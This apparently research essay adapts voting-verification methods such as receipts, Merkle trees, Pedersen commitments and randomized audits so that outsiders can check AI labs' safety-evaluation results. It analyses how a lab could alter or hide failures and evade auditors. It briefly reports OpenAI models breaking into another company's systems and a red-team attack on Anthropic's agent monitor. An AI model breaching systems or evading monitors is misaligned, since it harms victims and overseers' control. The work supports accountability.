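The Board of Elections liked the technology but worried that the procedures looked improvised and that nobody had peer-reviewed the system. It agreed to a compromise in which only paper ballots returned by post would count and voters could use the website as a test. To avoid posting special pens to everyone, the designers printed the candidates' codes in ordinary ink, so a voter could no longer prove a complaint by knowing a code. Only five of the 119 absentee voters submitted a ballot online. Two of those five, perhaps thinking they had already voted, never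 posted the paper version, so the city didn't count their votes.

### Checking in the laboratory

*Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues at Rice University, 2014) tested whether ordinary people could use voting systems that let them check their votes. In the study, 37 people in Houston voted with Scantegrity II, Helios and Prêt à Voter. They successfully cast only 58% of their ballots across the three systems, and about half with Scantegrity II.

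Fewer still managed to check their votes. Only 14 of the 37 participants did any kind of checking with Scantegrity II, even though the researchers had told them they would have to verify their votes. The ballot had 27 contests, each with a code to copy. Nine people tried to copy all the codes, and one got them all right.

The Scantegrity team objected that Rice had tested a different system. At Takoma Park the scanner sat on top of the ballot box, so a scanned ballot dropped straight in. At Rice the two were separate, and McBurnett and colleagues pointed out that the instructions, adapted from Takoma Park's, directed people to the scanner but didn't mention the box. All but one of the uncounted ballots failed because the participant had not both scanned the ballot and put it in the box. The team also complained, fairly, that the study had no comparison group using the same scanner and box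 without the codes.

*From Error to Error*, a follow-up by the Rice researchers (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2015), supports much of this. It found that people who failed to vote with Scantegrity II had most often not scanned their ballots. Across the three systems, participants failed to verify their votes 53% of the time, most commonly because they had never cast a ballot. The researchers think better design could probably remove these errors.

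The 58% figure is therefore poor evidence against confirmation codes, but the copying errors are harder to dismiss. Scanner design doesn't affect whether someone can copy 27 three-digit numbers correctly, and each mistake could lead an honest voter to complain about a vote that nobody had altered. Takoma Park's voters had at most six codes to copy, and one voter still confused an 8 with a 0. McBurnett and colleagues accept that the online checking steps need to be studied further and improved. A printed receipt would remove the need for copying, and the team had already suggested one after the 2009 election.

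### Discarded and duplicate receipts

Blank slips are one clue to which voters won't check their codes. Discarded receipts are another, and *The Trash Attack* (Benaloh and Lazarus, 2011) describes collecting them from the bins at the polling place. If an insider at Takoma Park had learned the ballot numbers of 168 Williams voters who weren't going to check, he could have tied the mayor's race without altering any of the 66 ballots that people looked up.

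Benaloh and Lazarus propose linking the receipts together. Each receipt would include a hash of the one before it from the same machine:

h(i) = H(r(i), h(i−1))

Here r(i) is the information on the i-th voter's receipt and h(i) is the new hash printed on it. If an insider later alters the 400th vote, every hash from the 400th onwards changes, so the 900th voter will find a mismatch even though her own vote is untouched. An observer who writes down the last hash at closing time can detect later changes to any vote on that machine.

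The remedy doesn't work against an insider who can alter a vote and its hash before the next person votes. His odds of being caught are then the same as without the remedy. If 5% of voters check, he can change ten ballots at random and escape detection about 60% of the time. The remedy also doesn't suit Scantegrity as used at Takoma Park, because voters wrote their own receipts by hand and the scanner would have to start printing them. Publishing receipts in voting order reduces privacy, since someone who watched the queue could work out which receipt belonged to whom, though not how that person voted.

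Another attack gives several voters the same receipt, and each voter's check still succeeds. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) called this a "clash attack" in *Clash Attacks on the Verifiability of E-Voting Systems*. In Scantegrity, a dishonest printer could make two copies of ballot 0001 with identical codes. If both voters choose Bob, both find his code, 4TX, on the website, although the website has only one line for both ballots. An accomplice can then use the number of a ballot that nobody received to add a vote for Alice, and the total number of ballots is still correct.

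The printer has to guess which two voters will choose the same candidate, because a voter who picks Alice when the other picks Bob will find the wrong code. This is easy in a district where nearly everyone votes for Bob. Extra receipt checks hardly help, since each voter sees the code she expects. To notice the fraud, the two voters would have to compare ballot numbers, and at Takoma Park's checking rate the chance that both even look theirs up is about 0.15%. A hand count would expose the fraud, because the box would contain two paper votes for Bob.

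### When a few checks are enough

The number of checks an election needs depends mostly on the margin. If k of N ballots are wrong, each random check misses with probability 1 − k/N, and c checks all miss with probability roughly e^(−ck/N). A 95% chance of detection therefore takes about 3N/k checks, or about 30 for Takoma Park's mayoral race. A city a thousand times larger with the same percentage margin would also need only about 30, a tiny share of its voters.

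Close races are much harder. If Williams had won by 20 votes, a cheat could have forced a tie by altering ten ballots. About 450 people would then have had to check for a 95% chance of catching him, a quarter of everyone who voted. (The shortcut gives a somewhat higher number, because it ignores the fact that checkers don't look at the same ballot twice.)

These small numbers apply only if a cheat has to choose which ballots to alter without knowing who will check. Every voter, including absentee voters, should therefore get a receipt, and no two receipts should be the same. Outsiders also need to save copies of the published codes from the start. Otherwise, an insider could alter the ballots that nobody had looked up after the deadline for complaints had passed.

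The people who check also have to notice a wrong code, report it and be able to show they didn't invent it, while there is still time to act. Takoma Park's voters could support a complaint with a hidden code, but the city certified the result before the deadline for complaints.

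## What a receipt proves and who could hold one for an evaluation

A voter in Takoma Park who found the right code on the website had good evidence that officials had recorded her ballot correctly, but not that they had added up the votes correctly. Similarly, a receipt for a safety evaluation would expose only some of the ways the lab in the running example could turn 60 failures into a reported 20.

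### Five claims in one

A lab that says nobody altered its results is making at least five claims, and voting researchers have names for some of them. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) divides the checking of an election into three parts. *Cast as intended* means a voter can get convincing evidence that her encoded vote matches her choice. *Recorded as cast* means she, or someone she asks, can find the same encoded vote on a public list. *Tallied as recorded* means anyone can confirm that the officials counted the listed votes correctly. In Scantegrity, the encoded vote is the confirmation code.

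| Claim | How a lab could break it | Scantegrity's check | Voting term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This record is included | It leaves number 1,207 out of the tree | The voter looks up her ballot | Recorded as cast |
| The record is unchanged since the commitment | It commits to a fail, then turns it into a pass | The voter compares the posted code with her slip | Recorded as cast |
| The tally follows from the records | It has 60 failing records and reports 20 | Shuffled tables and coin flips | Tallied as recorded |
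| No record is missing | It runs 2,040 attempts and drops 40 failures | Many voters' receipts, and a count of ballots | None of the three |
| The record was true when committed | It turns the fail into a pass, then commits | The voter marks the oval herself, and print audits tie codes to candidates | Cast as intended |

A holder who checks an inclusion proof also has to check the record's number. Otherwise the lab could put two versions of record 1,207 in the tree, prove to the holder that the failing version is there, and count the passing one in its results.

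Missing records are harder to detect, because a voter can only tell whether her own code has vanished. Elections address this by counting voters. Chaum and colleagues assume that the number of ballots cast is no larger than the number of voters who turned up. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) adds a requirement called eligibility verifiability, which means that people can check the list of those who voted and so catch added votes. An evaluation has no such list, and often only the lab knows how many times it ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, sensibly has separate questions about cryptographic commitments and unreported evaluations, since a lab can commit to every record it publishes and still leave many others unreported.

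The tally check is the easiest to carry over to evaluations. According to *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016), the voter usually has to check that officials encoded and recorded her vote correctly, but observers can check the tally just as well as voters can. Anyone could likewise check a lab's arithmetic without seeing any of the tests. Checking whether the records were true is harder, because an evaluation has no equivalent of the voter, who can check how her own vote was recorded.

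### The missing voter

The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. A receipt can expose a record that was false from the start only if its holder knows what the record should contain and didn't learn this from the organisation that made the record.
2. A voter meets this condition. She marked Bob herself, and she has 4TX on a slip in her pocket, where the officials can't change it.
3. In an internal evaluation, the lab writes the prompt, runs the model, grades the output and commits to the record. Nobody outside the lab knows what the record should contain.
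4. A receipt for an internal evaluation therefore can't expose a record that was false from the start. It shows only that the lab hasn't changed its mind since committing.

Voting researchers accept the first step. *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) explains that only the voter can check that the system contains her vote, "since only the voter knows their vote". The third step describes a common practice. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

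The argument seems valid, but how much it matters depends on when the lab commits to its records. Committing to each record within seconds of the verdict would stop somebody who saw a 3% failure rate from changing the records to get 1%. It wouldn't stop a lab that had programmed the harness from the start to record two out of every three failures as passes.

The third step is also the easiest to dispute, because outsiders take part in a lot of testing and some of them know enough to spot a false record.

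### Who could stand in for the voter

An outside red-teamer, whom a lab hires to try to make its model misbehave, is most like a voter. Suppose she typed in item 1,207 herself and watched the model get into the patient database. She has her own copy of the prompt and output, which the lab can't change. She would catch the lab if it left out her record, rewrote the transcript or marked the attempt as a pass, even if it did so before committing. But she wouldn't know for certain which model had answered her.

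The red-teamer would also have to convince other people. Bernhard and colleagues call a voting system *collection accountable* if a voter whose vote has gone missing can prove it to an independent party. Her copy is an ordinary text file that she could have edited, so it doesn't prove much unless the lab signed it at the time.

A red-teamer also may not be free to complain, whereas a voter doesn't need the officials' permission to say that her code is wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Unreleased models include unreleased "versions and snapshots", so what a red-teamer saw in an early test version could stay confidential after the launch. One excerpt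 ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after such a review.

Rivest and Smith's *Three Voting Protocols* describes an attack in which a cheat buys receipts from voters as they leave the polling place, then alters those votes, knowing that nobody can contest them. A strict confidentiality agreement gives a lab much the same advantage, because its red-teamers can't publicly contest altered results. A small exception to the agreement would fix this if it let a red-teamer say publicly whether her record matched the lab's, without describing what was in it.

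An outside evaluator that runs its own tests and keeps its own logs, as METR often does, knows the same things about many more records. It can also calculate the failure rate itself, so it would catch a false tally too. Unless its contract restricts publication, it can publish its own result and hardly needs a receipt.

Evaluators who work inside a lab may be less suited to holding a receipt than they sound. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, but according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic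 attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. In the other, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They arrived after the event and depended on the records that OpenAI gave them. They also couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

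To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators take off the premises, and they count company-managed devices as a safeguard. This is reasonable security, but if an evaluator's only notes are on the lab's laptop, the lab can change all of her evidence. She could leave with a salted hash of her notes, which would reveal nothing about them. The lab could then still delete the notes, but it couldn't edit them unnoticed.

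A contracted grader knows less than a red-teamer because he only gives verdicts on the transcripts that the lab sends him. If he fails transcript 1,207 and keeps a record of his verdicts, he can catch the lab changing that verdict to a pass, whether before or after committing. He can't tell whether the transcript was edited before he read it, and he knows nothing about transcripts that the lab never sent. The outside assessors who reviewed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models were in a similar position. OpenAI had retrained the models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and it shared transcripts with the assessors instead of asking them to repeat work that few organisations could afford. The assessors could judge the methods and would have noticed if OpenAI had later published something different from what they had read.

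Someone who writes a test item may know the prompt and what should count as a failure, but never see the model's answer. With a receipt, they could catch the lab dropping their item or replacing it with an easier one, but they couldn't check the lab's claim that the model had passed.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement that would help the evaluator. They put private test items and a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into a hardware-protected computing environment where Google couldn't see the items and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. Some of the items came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, and others from Singapore's AI safety institute. In this design, the evaluator receives the overall scores and the environment then shuts down. She can therefore catch a lab that publishes a false overall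 score, even without a receipt for any record, but she can't go back and check an individual verdict.

### Planted failures and automated runs

An auditor could also slip a finished transcript of an obvious failure into the pile that goes to the graders. Because she already knows the correct verdict, she would catch the lab if it dropped the transcript or marked it as a pass. Planting a prompt wouldn't be enough, because she can't predict how the model will respond.

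Election designers use the same method. Benaloh and colleagues suggest testing voting systems at random with dummy votes. Observers can watch and film these tests because no real voter's privacy is at stake. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) proposes a scheme in which officials cast one vote for every candidate before the polls open, later check that these votes appear in the published list, and subtract them from the result. An auditor would have to subtract her planted failures in the same way.

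A handful of planted failures would be surprisingly effective. Suppose the auditor plants five, so that the graders find 65 failures instead of 60. The lab picks 40 of the 65 to turn into passes, without knowing which five are hers. The chance that it happens to avoid all five is

C(25, 5) / C(65, 5) ≈ 0.6%

Even with three planted failures, the lab would alter results undetected less than 5% of the time. A lab that wants a better score alters only failures, so any planted failure might be altered, whereas a random sample of 100 records contains only about three failures.

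It is hard to stop the lab from recognising planted failures. The lab runs the computers, so it could look for the session in which its model produced a planted transcript and find that there wasn't one. A rigged voting machine could also detect Gat's dummy votes, because they arrive before the polls open. Planted failures would probably catch a manager who can edit verdicts but can't see the server logs. They are much less likely to catch a lab whose engineers take part in the fraud.

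In a fully automated internal run, the harness sends the prompts, another model grades the answers, and a program commits to the records. Nobody outside the lab sees any of this, and perhaps nobody inside reads a given record either. The lab could give the receipt to a journalist, but she would know only what the lab had told her, and she could detect only changes made after the commitment. The missing-voter argument applies in full to these runs. A record can also be false without anyone lying, because labs use their own models as graders during training and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, such graders can be fooled or biased. Automated runs probably produce most of the percentages in a system card, because few labs would run thousands of attempts by hand.

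### When the lab knows who can check

Suppose outside red-teamers hold receipts for 100 of the 2,000 records, and all of them check their receipts. The lab hired them and knows which sessions were theirs. If their records fail at the same 3% rate as the rest, they hold about three of the 60 failures, and the lab can choose the 40 records it alters from the other 57. The red-teamers then have no chance of catching an altered record. If their 100 records were instead a random sample that the lab couldn't predict, they would have an 87% chance of catching at least one, the same as an auditor who opened 100 records at random.

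Adding holders doesn't help until there are a great many. The lab needs to hide 40 of the 60 failures, which it can do safely until outsiders hold more than 20 of them. At a 3% failure rate, that takes around 670 holders, enough to cover a third of the records. Even then, the holders only limit how much the lab can understate the failure rate. With 1,000 holders, outsiders would have about 30 failures, and the lab could hide the other 30 and safely report 1.5%, half the true rate. With 100 holders, it could safely report 0.15%.

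In elections, Benaloh and colleagues write, verification "hinges on the unpredictability of voters". A lab has a list of its contractors.

### Three replies

The simplest reply is to give every record a holder, as Benaloh and Lazarus recommend for voters, so that the lab can't tell which holders will check. Handing out 2,000 receipts is easy, but it achieves little unless the holders have seen the transcripts, which the lab wants as few people as possible to see.

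Contracted graders might be an acceptable compromise. Twenty graders could read 100 transcripts each and keep only a list of verdicts, which contains nothing hazardous. Later, one grader the lab can't predict would compare his list with the lab's records. To avoid detection, the lab would concentrate its changes on as few graders as possible. But if each grader recorded three failures, altering 40 failures would still affect at least 14 of the 20 graders, so the chance of catching the lab would be at least 70%. If two graders checked, it would be at least 92%.

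The lab could still cheat before grading started by sending the same harmless transcript to two graders under different numbers. Both graders would confirm a pass, and they would notice the duplicate only if they compared transcripts.

Another reply is to hide who holds the receipts. Rivest and Smith designed ThreeBallot, a voting system in which each voter casts three paper ballots and takes home a copy of one. The copies protect only a third of the ballots, but nobody knows which third. They also propose "floating receipts", where a voter drops her receipt into a bin and leaves with a copy of somebody else's. A cheat who buys a receipt then can't be sure it is the only copy. Red-teamers could do something similar by giving their logs to an independent body, which would check some of them without telling the lab which.

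This would protect the red-teamers' 100 records, since the lab couldn't make one safe to alter by silencing the person who made it. It wouldn't protect the other 1,900. Rivest and Smith's solution for elections is to let some voters cast an ordinary single ballot, with no receipt, into the same box as everybody else's. A cheat can't tell which ballots have receipts, so he has reason to leave them all alone. For this to work in an evaluation, the people who run the lab's computers would have to be unable to tell outside sessions from internal ones, which seems very hard to arrange.

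The most practical fix is to have an auditor open 100 records picked by public lottery instead of relying on holders, which brings the chance of catching the 40 changed verdicts back to 87%. But unlike a voter, who knows how they voted, the auditor doesn't know what the original transcript said. If the lab had swapped the transcript of number 1,207 for a refusal before committing, the verdict and the transcript would agree and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Observers who audit Scantegrity ballots avoid this problem because they compare the officials' commitments with paper ballots they took from the voters' own pile. Forging 40 transcripts is more work than changing 40 verdicts and might involve more people, but a language model could write them in minutes.

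It also leaves the public relying on the auditor. Benaloh and colleagues say that a system isn't truly end-to-end verifiable "if only a privileged few are able to verify at all", and a scheme that lets only approved auditors read the transcripts would fail that test. The auditors in turn rely on the lab for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to the most advanced AI systems still depends in practice on the developer's discretion.

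## A receipt scheme for an evaluation, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a scheme that gives AI evaluations voting-style receipts, although a few proposals come close. *Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that labs make an unalterable record of the runs behind each system card, including complete transcripts, and later reveal what outsiders need to check it. The company GLACIS advertises receipts for safety tests. Its software hashes the prompts and outputs on the customer's own computers, and outside witnesses timestamp the hash and enter it in a public log.

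*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) presents the most fully worked design. A skill is a folder of instructions that an AI agent reads when a task calls for it, and the design helps websites that list skills determine which ones work. An examiner commits to the rules of the exam before it starts. The agent then attempts each question with and without the skill, and a Merkle root fixes each set of transcripts. Trials with real models cost less than $10 each. Anyone can recompute the decision to list a skill, but only because the transcripts are public, and publishing them wouldn't be safe for a test of dangerous abilities.

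The illustrative scheme below keeps the transcripts private. It is built from standard parts for the example of 2,000 records, and no lab uses it.

### A code for each verdict

The most literal translation of Scantegrity treats the grader as the voter and the verdict as the vote. Before the evaluation, the lab generates two random codes for each record, one for a pass and one for a fail, and publishes commitments to all 4,000 codes. For record 1,207, the pass code is Q8D and the fail code is 3VN. A contracted grader reads the transcript, chooses "fail", sees 3VN and writes it down.

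After grading, the lab posts one code for each record, and shuffled tables prove that the codes match the reported total. If somebody has changed the verdict on record 1,207 to a pass, the lab has to post Q8D instead of 3VN, and the grader will notice. Knowing 3VN supports his complaint, because he would be very unlikely to know it if he had chosen "pass".

Software is a poor substitute for invisible ink. A dishonest printer has to misprint a ballot before he knows whether somebody will vote on it or audit it, but a dishonest grading program can wait until the grader clicks and then show Q8D for either choice. It may also be able to detect when an auditor is testing it. The lab could avoid this by giving graders printed scratch-off cards with one panel for each verdict, like the cards Takoma Park's absentee voters received in 2011. Observers would audit spare cards, and an untouched "pass"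 panel would show that the grader hadn't chosen "pass".

A more serious problem is that the code covers only the verdict. A vote is a single mark, so a code can stand for all of it, but a record also includes a transcript that may be thousands of words long. If someone rewrote the transcript of 1,207, the code 3VN would still be correct. The codes also don't help when the grader is a program, because the lab can edit what the program wrote down.

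Scantegrity uses codes mainly to stop voters from proving how they voted, which isn't a concern when the lab already knows every verdict. Codes would still suit a grader who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because he could show the code 3VN to a journalist without disclosing his verdict.

### A signed commitment to the whole record

A simpler scheme drops the codes and commits to everything in the record. As soon as the grader gives his verdict, the lab's software makes four salted commitments: to the test item, the transcript, the verdict and the identifying details. It then hashes them together with the record's number:

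r = H(1207, c_item, c_transcript, c_verdict, c_details)

The value r is the commitment to the whole record. Because each part has its own commitment, the lab can open one and keep the rest closed. A grader who isn't allowed to keep hazardous text can keep just the verdict, its salt and the other three commitments, which are enough to recompute r. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed instructions, similarly logs only commitments to sensitive values, which the operator can open later if somebody needs to see the values.

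The lab signs r and gives it to the grader immediately. Once all 2,000 records are complete, the lab builds the Merkle tree, publishes the root in a public log and sends each receipt holder an inclusion proof. A full receipt is about 500 bytes and contains the record's number, r, the root, the 11 hashes of the proof and the lab's signature.

Holders should keep the proof themselves so they don't have to ask the lab for it during a dispute. *MemMark* (2026), a design for tracing changes to an AI agent's long-term memory, stores an inclusion proof with each record from the start. An auditor can then check any one record even if others have disappeared.

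The early signature protects the record during the days or weeks before the root exists. If the lab changes the verdict on 1,207 in that time, the published root won't cover the grader's r. He can prove this without revealing anything about the record, because the lab signed his r and published the root. Without the signature, the lab could say that he made up his r.

Evaluation software often lacks even this much protection. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing AI agents. The format's current release produces unsigned reports, which "any party in the chain could edit", but its developers plan to add hashes and signatures.

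Unlike the codes, the signed commitment protects the transcript as well as the verdict, and the lab doesn't have to prepare anything for each record in advance. But the codes are better evidence of what the grader originally chose. If the software records a pass when he clicks "fail", the lab's signature shows only that the lab recorded a pass. The grader can fix this by recomputing r before he moves on to the next transcript and adding his own signature if r is correct. The lab then can't produce a properly signed record of a pass unless he agrees to it or somebody steals his key.

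### Adding up hidden verdicts

A lab that has committed to 60 failures could still report 20, because outsiders can't add up verdicts that they can't see. The lab can let them check the total by using a Pedersen commitment for each verdict instead of a hash:

C = g^v × h^s (mod p)

Here v is the verdict, with 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, and s is the salt. The numbers g, h and p are public, and "mod p" means dividing by p and keeping the remainder. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of all the commitments is a commitment to the sum of the verdicts, and its salt is the sum of the salts.

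A toy version with g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23 is small enough to work by hand. The lab keeps the verdicts and salts secret and publishes only the last column:

| Record | Verdict (v) | Salt (s) | Commitment (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,205 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,206 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1,207 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 1,208 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 1,209 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

For record 1,207, the calculation is 2^1 × 3^2 = 18. For record 1,208, it is 3^9 = 19,683, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23.

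The lab announces that there were two failures and that the salts add up to 27. To check this, an outsider multiplies the published commitments:

12 × 2 × 18 × 18 × 3 = 23,328, which leaves a remainder of 6

The outsider then computes the commitment that the lab's announcement implies. The product 2^2 × 3^27 also leaves a remainder of 6, so the announced total is right, and the outsider has not learned which two records failed.

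Records 1,207 and 1,208 have the same commitment, 18, even though one is a fail and the other a pass. An outsider who sees only the commitment can't tell which verdict produced it, and more computing power wouldn't help, because either verdict can produce any commitment with the right salt.

The same fact would let the lab cheat in the toy version by opening 1,207 as a pass with a salt of 9. Finding that second salt takes a few seconds when p is 23, but when p has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do it without knowing which power of g equals h. The lab therefore mustn't be free to choose h, so designers usually derive it by hashing a public phrase.

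In the full example, the lab would publish all four commitments for each of the 2,000 records. Anyone could then rebuild the Merkle tree and confirm that the tally and the receipts refer to the same records. If the lab tried to enter two versions of record 1,207, outsiders could detect it because both would be on the list. They could also recompute the usual confidence interval, which for a pass-or-fail test depends only on the number of failures and records.

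### The proof that a verdict is 0 or 1

So far, the lab can still cheat by hiding a negative number. If 60 records failed and the lab commits to −40 instead of 0 for one record that passed, the committed verdicts add up to 20, and the product of the commitments opens correctly to that total. The false commitment looks like any other, so the lab has to prove that each committed verdict is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.

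If the verdict is 0, C is a power of h. If it is 1, C divided by g is a power of h. The lab proves that it knows the exponent in one of these two cases. For each case, it publishes an opening number, a challenge and an answer. Anyone who knows the exponent can answer any challenge, but it is possible to fake an answer without knowing it by choosing the challenge first and working backwards to a suitable opening number.

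The proof lets the lab fake one case but not both. The two challenges must add up to the hash of both opening numbers, which anyone can compute. The lab picks the challenge for the false case and works backwards from it. The hash then determines the challenge for the true case, which the lab can answer because it knows the exponent. The finished proof looks the same whichever case was true. If the hidden value were −40, both cases would be false, and the lab would have to fake both answers while choosing only one challenge.

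*Audit-or-Cast* (2026), a voting design, uses the same components. Voters post Pedersen commitments with a proof that the vote is valid, and the officials who count the votes multiply the commitments together. Each voter also splits her vote into shares so that no single official can read it. A lab could skip that step because it already knows the verdicts.

With 256-bit elliptic curves, the usual way to keep these commitments short, the proof adds only about 128 bytes per record. The whole public list, including the four commitments for each record, would be about half a megabyte, so a receipt holder could download it all and wouldn't need an inclusion proof.

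Elliptic curves are also the main weakness. If Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves is right, a lab that knew how to break them could open the product of its commitments to any total it liked. The individual verdicts would stay perfectly hidden, but the tally would no longer prove that the reported total was correct.

Some evaluations give a score from 0 to 10 instead of a pass or a fail. The lab would then need a longer proof to show that each score is within the range. Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover much more than the tally. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) includes the model's computation in the proof, which is far more demanding than adding up verdicts.

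### Shuffled tables for the same records

Scantegrity's shuffled tables could check the same total without elliptic curves. Each of the five records in the toy example would have two codes, one for "pass" and one for "fail". A table would hold three lists, each in its own random order: the ten codes, ten spaces for marks, and ten verdicts, five of them "pass" and five "fail". After grading, the lab would fill in five marks, and a coin flip would decide which half of the table the lab opened. If it opened the half with the verdicts, everyone would see that two marks led to "fail" and three to "pass".

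For 2,000 records, the ten tables that reduce a cheater's chance of escaping detection to one in 1,024 would have 40,000 rows in total. With four commitments per row, as in Scantegrity, there would be 160,000 commitments. They would take up about five megabytes, which is ten times the size of the Pedersen list but still smaller than many photo files.

The tables are easier to understand, since a reader could check a small one by hand, and they need only ordinary hash commitments. However, the lab has to prepare them before grading starts, and they prove only the totals it planned for. With Pedersen commitments, the lab can later prove how many failures came from cybersecurity items by multiplying only the commitments for those items, although every subtotal reveals a little more about the individual records.

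Pedersen commitments seem the better choice for evaluations as long as their mathematical assumptions hold, because labs usually report results by category and a false total would almost certainly be detected. A cautious lab could also prepare the tables and keep them as a backup.

### Opening 150 records to an auditor

Neither method catches a lab that changes 40 verdicts before it commits, because the list then really does contain 20 failures. To deal with this, the lab could open some of the records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement:

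1. The lab publishes the list of commitments and enters the root in a public log.
2. A public lottery draw, two days later, picks 150 of the 2,000 records by a rule that the lab announced beforehand.
3. The lab opens those records to the auditor, on its own premises if it prefers.
4. The auditor publishes the number of records she checked and the number with a problem.

The probability that the sample contains at least one of the 40 altered records is

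1 − C(1960, 150) / C(2000, 150) ≈ 96%

On average the sample would contain three altered records.

The lottery has to come after the commitment. Otherwise the lab could keep its changes out of the sample, or restore the three altered verdicts once they were drawn. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a company trained a model as agreed, the company likewise posts its commitments before a random draw decides which stretches of the training to check. Chettupalli and Dingari choose their exam questions by combining the examiner's secret with a public random number that is generated only after the examiner commits.

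For each record, the auditor first recomputes the commitments from the contents and salts to confirm that she is reading what the lab committed to. She then reads the test item and the transcript and writes down her own verdict. The lab opens its verdict only after she has done this. The separate commitments make this blind grading possible, which matters because a grader who has seen the lab's verdict will tend to agree with it. She also checks that the model version and date match the system card, and that the test item fits the published description. If a red-teamer or a contracted grader has a receipt for the record, the auditor compares that too.

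The lab might say that it has lost a record or that the text is too dangerous to open. The average sample contains only three altered records, so a few excuses would be enough to hide the fraud. The auditor should therefore count any record that the lab won't open as altered. *OVIG* assumes that the company keeps its evidence available, but an evaluation would need to penalize a lab that doesn't.

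The 96% figure also assumes that the auditor recognises every altered verdict and that one is enough to raise the alarm. If she noticed only half of them, the chance of finding any would fall to about 79%. Honest graders also disagree with each other. If she disagreed with 2% of the lab's honest verdicts, she would expect three such disagreements in a sample of 150, the same as the expected number of altered verdicts. She could check which side the disagreements favour, since honest mistakes should go both ways, while a lab trying to look safe would only change fails to passes. Six disagreements that all favoured the lab would be suspicious, but one would be weak evidence.

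Even a perfect score wouldn't confirm the reported 1% failure rate. A lab that had altered 38 verdicts would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing the audit. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the audit rules out much larger frauds, but as many as 58 of the records, or 2.9%, could be failures. To detect ten altered verdicts with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to open about 520 records.

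At 20 minutes each, 150 transcripts would take 50 hours to read and 520 would take over 170. The auditor could save time by running her own grading program on all 2,000 transcripts inside the lab and reading only those where it disagreed with the lab's verdict. This would probably catch more wrong verdicts than reading a random sample, if the program graded well, but the lab would have to let outside software read every transcript. Neither the auditor nor the program would detect a forged transcript.

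If the grader is automated, the lab could also make its verdicts harder to change before the commitment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores grant applications inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can sign a statement of which program it ran. The system hashes the application and the model's assessment and signs the hashes before anything leaves the protected area. If a lab ran its grading model this way, a manager couldn't change a fail to a pass without invalidating the signature, but could still give the grader a false transcript.

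### Transcripts that both sides sign

The nearest working system for signing transcripts is Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), a prototype that Xing, Li and colleagues built with court cases in mind (*VCT*, 2026). Investigators have cited a defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent, and people suing AI companies have submitted whole conversations. Screenshots are easy to forge, and the company can edit the copy on its server, so neither side has much reason to trust the other's version.

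VCT hashes each question and its answer together, along with the model's settings, any attached files, the time and the hash of the previous exchange. If the user asks for a new answer or edits an old question, the conversation splits into branches. A Merkle tree combines the branches of each conversation, and another combines all the user's conversations into a single root for the account. The user and the server both sign this root.

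The server then can't rewrite an old answer without contradicting its own signature, and the user can't make up an answer the server never gave. If the user deletes a conversation, VCT leaves a marker in its place with a hash that still depends on the old contents. The user can also share a few exchanges with someone else, who can check both signatures without relying on the company's website.

Xing and colleagues tested the prototype on a laptop, with 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange. The hashes and signatures increased storage by 0.9%. Adding an exchange took about 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. These times exclude time spent on the network and running the model. The prototype repeats a lot of work at every update, so it slows down as the account grows. Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of exchanges,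 adding the 2,000th record would take only about a fifth of a second.

VCT would help outside red-teamers, because each would leave with a copy of her session that the lab had signed. The lab would have to sign during the session, before it knew which results it would want to change.

VCT would do much less for an internal evaluation, in which the lab is both the user and the server and holds both keys. Xing and colleagues do not cover collusion between user and server in their security analysis. VCT also has no verdicts and no tally, since a court does not need a failure rate. It relies mainly on the user's own devices to detect when the server shows different histories to different people. A red-teamer with one laptop would have no other device to compare with, so she should send each signed root to somebody else.

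### Logs of what agents do

Other designers have built logs for AI agents, patterned after Certificate Transparency. These logs record each action separately, such as every command the model typed to get into the patient database.

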